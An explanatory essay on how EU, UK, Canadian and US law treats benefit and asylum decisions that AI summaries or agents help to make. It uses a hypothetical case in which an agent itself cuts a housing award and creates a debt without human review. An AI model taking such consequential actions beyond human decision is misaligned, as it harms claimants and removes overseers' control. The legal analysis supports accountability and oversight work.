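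A professional who approves an unread document misleads whoever relies on it, even when an impossible quota left no time to read it. The argument that the caseworker should have refused to sign has some force where refusal is a real option, but much less where refusing means missing a target, as it might for the social workers who had two minutes to look over a note. A caseworker who had the time and the source but never opened the file has less excuse, and the access log can help distinguish the two cases.

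Who can fairly be blamed for a missed error depends on who controlled the conditions of the review. The owner named under Canada's guide should be someone who can reduce the reviewers' workload or switch the agent off. Reviewers also need a third button, besides "approve" and "reject", to record that they did not have time to check a change. Changes marked this way would stay pending, and the owner would see how many there were.

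## What the law requires when a model helps to decide

The law may treat a cut in housing support as a partly or wholly automated decision even when a caseworker has signed it. Suppose a caseworker reads a model's summary that gives the claimant's income as £1,240, never opens the file, and approves a reduction of £620. The caseworker could have refused, but the decision rested entirely on the summary's income figure. Whether the summary counts as part of the decision depends on which law applies.

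| Law | When the summary matters | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The decision-maker draws strongly on an automated result | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| EU AI Act | The system's purpose is to help with certain kinds of decision | The supplier and the office have duties before anyone complains |
| UK data protection law | No person is meaningfully involved in the decision | The claimant can demand a human decision |
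| UK public law | The official misses relevant evidence or treats the person unfairly | A court can quash the decision |

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation could once argue that the article did not apply to it whenever someone else made the final choice. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) made that argument much harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

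A lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

The court held that calculating the score could itself be the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score played a "determining role". A narrower reading could also have left the woman without an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not owe her one, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

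Article 22 prohibits automated decisions even if the person never objects. Such a decision is lawful only if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. A benefits office would normally need such a law, since people who depend on a payment can hardly refuse consent.

The judgment does not define "strongly". A 2023 commentary published on Verfassungsblog notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. If a lender refused only 70% of applicants with low scores, a court would have to decide whether that counts as "strongly".

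### Does the same reasoning cover a summary?

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* expected the judgment to matter well beyond credit. It arguably extends to summaries, because a caseworker who reads only the summary cannot weigh a fact it omits. Once the summary gives £1,240, the fixed rule of 50 pence in the pound determines the result, and the caseworker's approval does not change it. A similar gap in protection arises because the claimant can ask the caseworker for reasons, but the caseworker does not know that the summary left out the cut in working hours.

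The case against treating a summary as an automated decision is that a summary, unlike a score, need not point to an outcome. Everyone in SCHUFA accepted that scoring was profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate something about a person, such as their finances or reliability. A summary that only repeats facts contains no such evaluation. The gap in legal protection is also smaller than in SCHUFA, because one office holds both the summary and the file and can check one against the other. And if strong influence on a decision were enough, a machine translation of an asylum interview would be an automated decision, since a caseworker who does not speak the language relies on it completely.

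The case against is stronger when the caseworker reads a plain summary alongside the file. It is much weaker if the summary reads "Income has risen, so reduce the support" and caseworkers approve the change without looking further, because the recommendation then works much like a low credit score.

How often caseworkers follow the model is a poor guide to whether they check its recommendations. If 9% of recommendations are wrong, caseworkers who catch 70% of the errors still follow the model about 94% of the time, compared with 100% for caseworkers who catch none. Both rates could count as "almost all cases", although only the first group is checking. An office would get better evidence by measuring how often caseworkers follow recommendations that it knows to be wrong.

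When an agent changes an award by itself, the decision is automated however the law is read, so the argument above is not needed. The July run that raised the reduction to £620 and created a debt was a decision of this kind.

No court appears to have ruled on whether a model-written summary forms part of an official's decision. The nearest example is Evans v HMRC (2025), in which a British tax tribunal judge disclosed using an AI tool to summarise documents for a procedural ruling. The judge treated the summaries as a first draft and checked that they were accurate. The tribunal did not have to decide whether this was lawful, so the case sets no precedent, but an office could reasonably copy the judge's practice.

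### What an explanation has to contain

People subject to an automated decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises an Austrian case in which the court explained what this means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The credit company then sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

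The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance.

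In the housing-support case, a good explanation would be short: "We used an income of £1,240, which was entered on 5 July. With an income of £980, your reduction would have stayed at £490." The claimant could see at once what was wrong. The office would not meet the standard by sending the claimant the model's instructions and the full log, but it still needs the log to find out which figure the agent used.

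Other rights apply even if the claimant cannot show that a decision was automated. A summary about a claimant is personal data, so the claimant can normally ask for a copy and have inaccurate facts corrected. For someone with a wrong income figure on file, this is often the quicker route.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, an EU law from 2024, regulates systems according to their intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes evaluating whether people qualify for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing or reclaiming those benefits. It also includes helping authorities to examine asylum applications, so a system can be high-risk even if an official makes every decision.

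Article 6 contains an exception for systems that do not materially influence the outcome. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) lists four ways to qualify: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or does a preparatory task. A company selling summaries would probably rely on the last.

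The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make that difficult. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wants all four conditions to be read narrowly. It would also deny the exception to part of a larger system, including an agentic one, if the combined output materially influences a decision about a person. For example, a supplier could not split such an agent into a search tool, a summary tool and a calculator and claim the exception for each.

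Freshfields, another law firm, reports that having a person involved does not by itself remove a system from the high-risk group. Wilson Sonsini adds that human involvement can indicate that an exception applies, and gives the example of a system that organises information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. Software that puts the documents in a case file in date order is similar. A tool that summarises asylum interviews does more than organise information, because it selects what the caseworker reads first and may omit a detail on which the applicant's credibility depends. It should count as high-risk, although the guidelines are a draft and only a court can settle this.

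According to a specialist quoted in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, so the exception cannot apply. A model summarising a claimant's file could write "The recorded income is £980", which restates a fact, but it could also write "The claimant tends to report changes late", which evaluates the claimant's reliability. A supplier that relies on the exception would have to keep such evaluations out of every summary, which would be hard to guarantee.

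### Duties and dates under the AI Act

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Supplier | The system must be able to log events automatically |
| 14 | Supplier | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias |
| 26 | Office using the system | Trained staff with real authority must oversee it, and the office must monitor it, keep its logs and tell people that it helps to decide their cases |
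| 86 | Office using the system | A person harmed by a decision can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were |

The office must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months may be too short for benefit decisions, because a claimant could still be challenging the decision after that.

Article 86 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, so a claimant would not have to show that the caseworker relied on the summary alone. But the right covers only high-risk systems. If a supplier successfully claims the exception for preparatory tasks, the claimant loses the right to this explanation.

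Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules on classification, logging, oversight and deployers will apply to benefits and asylum systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

A system already on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment also extends the grace period to further copies of the same product, so an office could install a system in 2029 that someone else had first used in 2027 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

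This arrangement is awkward for language models because a supplier may replace the model inside a product several times a year, and a new model could change which facts appear in the summaries. It would be reasonable to treat many of these replacements as significant changes in design, but suppliers have an incentive to disagree.

It is less clear when Article 86, the right to an explanation, takes effect. The amendment's preamble postpones only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. On that reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Until December 2027, a claimant would do better to rely on the GDPR, which already applies.

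### Where agents fit

The AI Act does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does not need to, because an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. An agent works with some autonomy, infers from its input how to produce an output, and can affect the world outside the model.

On their account, the Act's requirements for an agent depend on the field in which it works, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. The requirements are fairly light for an agent that answers customers' questions and processes refunds. The same model is high-risk when it is connected to a recruitment system, where it ranks applicants and drafts rejections. By the same reasoning, an agent that schedules appointments for a benefits office becomes high-risk once the office lets it assess eligibility.

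Nannini and colleagues therefore advise suppliers to start with a complete list of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. In the housing-support case, the list would include the debt and the letter as well as the award. A list that described the product only as a "case assistant" would omit the debt and the letter.

The provider of the model and the provider of the agent may be different organisations with different duties. An office that sets up a general AI office assistant to decide who qualifies for support also becomes a provider in law, with the duties that apply to high-risk systems. A manager may not realise this if they think they have only changed a setting.

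The paper's most important conclusion is that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The Act requires people to oversee and assess the system, which they cannot do if they cannot see how it changes. The paper also found that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. The Commission's draft guidelines have since addressed how agents are classified, but most practical questions about oversight remain open.

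### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in taking it. Organisations may now make many such decisions, provided they tell the person affected, let them comment on and challenge the result, and offer human intervention.

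Decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, face stricter limits. They generally require explicit consent, or a legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. Nearly every asylum claim and most disability benefit claims contain such data, but a housing-support decision based on income alone may not involve any.

The Act does not specify how much involvement is meaningful. An organisation must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make more detailed rules. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but need not follow it, because the EU court decided it after Brexit. A caseworker is probably meaningfully involved if they can compare the summary with the file and change the outcome, but probably not if they have 40 summaries to approve and no time to open a file, whatever the procedure manual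 requires.

One agent run may also contain several decisions. Suppose a caseworker approves the wording of the overpayment letter after the agent has cut the award and created the debt. The caseworker took part in sending the letter but not in the other two actions, so one approval at the end does not make the whole run a human decision.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published a report on agents in January 2026. The ICO expects agents to increase automated decision-making, and it holds organisations responsible for the agents they use. It warns against vague purposes and against connecting agents to databases that a task does not need. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that false information could "cascade" between tools and databases, and that an organisation may struggle to find and correct everything it holds about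 one person.

These are early thoughts rather than detailed instructions. The regulator promised consultations on new guidance during 2026 and is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The Act already applies, so an office should not wait for the guidance or the code before deciding what its reviewers must read.

### Are the asylum tools lawful?

Public law applies to officials whether or not they use AI. They must consider the relevant evidence, take reasonable steps to inform themselves and treat people fairly. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but legislation or fairness often requires them. In asylum cases, courts expect the reasoning to show that the official considered every factor that might help the applicant.

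Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) applies these duties to the Home Office's two tools. The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote this legal opinion in February, before the case summaries went into general use. They are more confident in some arguments than in others, but campaigners often shorten their conclusion to say that the tools are likely unlawful. Doughty Street Chambers' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making at significant risk* is more cautious.

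| Problem | The opinion's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Applicants do not know about the tools | Likely to be unlawful |
| A caseworker relies on a summary instead of the full source | Significant risk of missing relevant evidence |
| A summary is wrong | Significant risk that the decision rests on a factual error |
| The department does not properly test accuracy, bias, effects on decisions and alternatives | Significant risk of breaching its duty to inquire |
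| A case summary is inaccurate, or applicants cannot see and correct it | Breach of data protection law |

The opinion accepts that missed evidence would not be a problem if caseworkers used the summaries but still considered all the source material. It found no sign that caseworkers had handed their decisions over to the tools. Letting AI determine claims would violate the department's human rights duty to assess rigorously whether someone faces torture or inhuman treatment abroad.

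The opinion is somewhat harsh on the department here. It criticises the apparent lack of clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the source material, but it also quotes a Home Office reply that they must review the full transcript, so the requirement does exist, at least for interviews. An applicant who wanted to prove that a caseworker had not followed it would probably need the access log.

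The argument about fairness is stronger because it does not depend on what the caseworker read. The Home Office said it would not tell applicants about the summary because it is an additional aid and does not replace the transcript. That position has some support, since officials do not usually have to disclose their working notes and applicants already know what they said. But applicants cannot know what a summary left out or changed unless they see it. Sending it would cost little, and the department should do so whether or not a court requires it.

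Data protection law has an exemption for immigration control, but only where giving people their data protection rights would be likely to prejudice that control. The paper finds no reason to think that telling applicants about a summary of their own interview would have that effect. The department may have an answer, but it would have to explain how telling them would harm immigration control.

The government's main position, as Norris told Parliament, is that the summary tool is only an aid and people decide asylum claims. This addresses the charge that AI decides them, but not the complaint about missing evidence.

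Under the government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, departments should keep meaningful human control and be open about their use of AI. According to the opinion, they probably have no legal duty to follow the whole document, but courts are likely to consider it when judging whether they acted reasonably. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the playbook's principles and referred to the pilots in its explanation. That explanation covers the pilots, which took place in 2024, before the playbook existed, but not the later rollout.

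Critics also object that the public cannot see the department's assessments of the tools. Norris said the Home Office had completed an equality assessment and a data protection assessment before the pilots began. It intended to publish an updated equality assessment once both tools were in use, but had not confirmed whether it would publish the data protection assessment. Both were in use by the end of April, and on 2 June Alsherif and Deen reported that neither assessment was public.

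Equality law requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. The opinion says only that the Home Office has not been shown to have done this, and the department may have completed assessments that it has not published. However, a completed assessment may still be inadequate. In the Bridges case in 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the same duty because it had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The Home Office would need to show what it tested, and publishing the assessments would be the simplest way to do so.

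### How Canada and the United States draw the line

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it, which avoids much of the argument about whether the rules cover summaries. Federal departments must assess a system's likely impact before using it and publish the results. The requirements for explanation and human involvement increase with the impact, and at the two highest impact levels a person must make the final decision.

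American federal agencies have a narrower test. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires extra safeguards when an AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or other significant effects, including testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. A summary would probably meet this test if the official read nothing else, but an agency could argue that it does not if the official also opened the file. Agencies decide for themselves whether their systems meet the test, and they can waive some of the safeguards.

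The memorandum does not bind state governments. If Kansas used a language model to summarise unemployment claims, a claimant there would have to rely mainly on state law, the federal rules for unemployment insurance and the constitutional right to a fair hearing.
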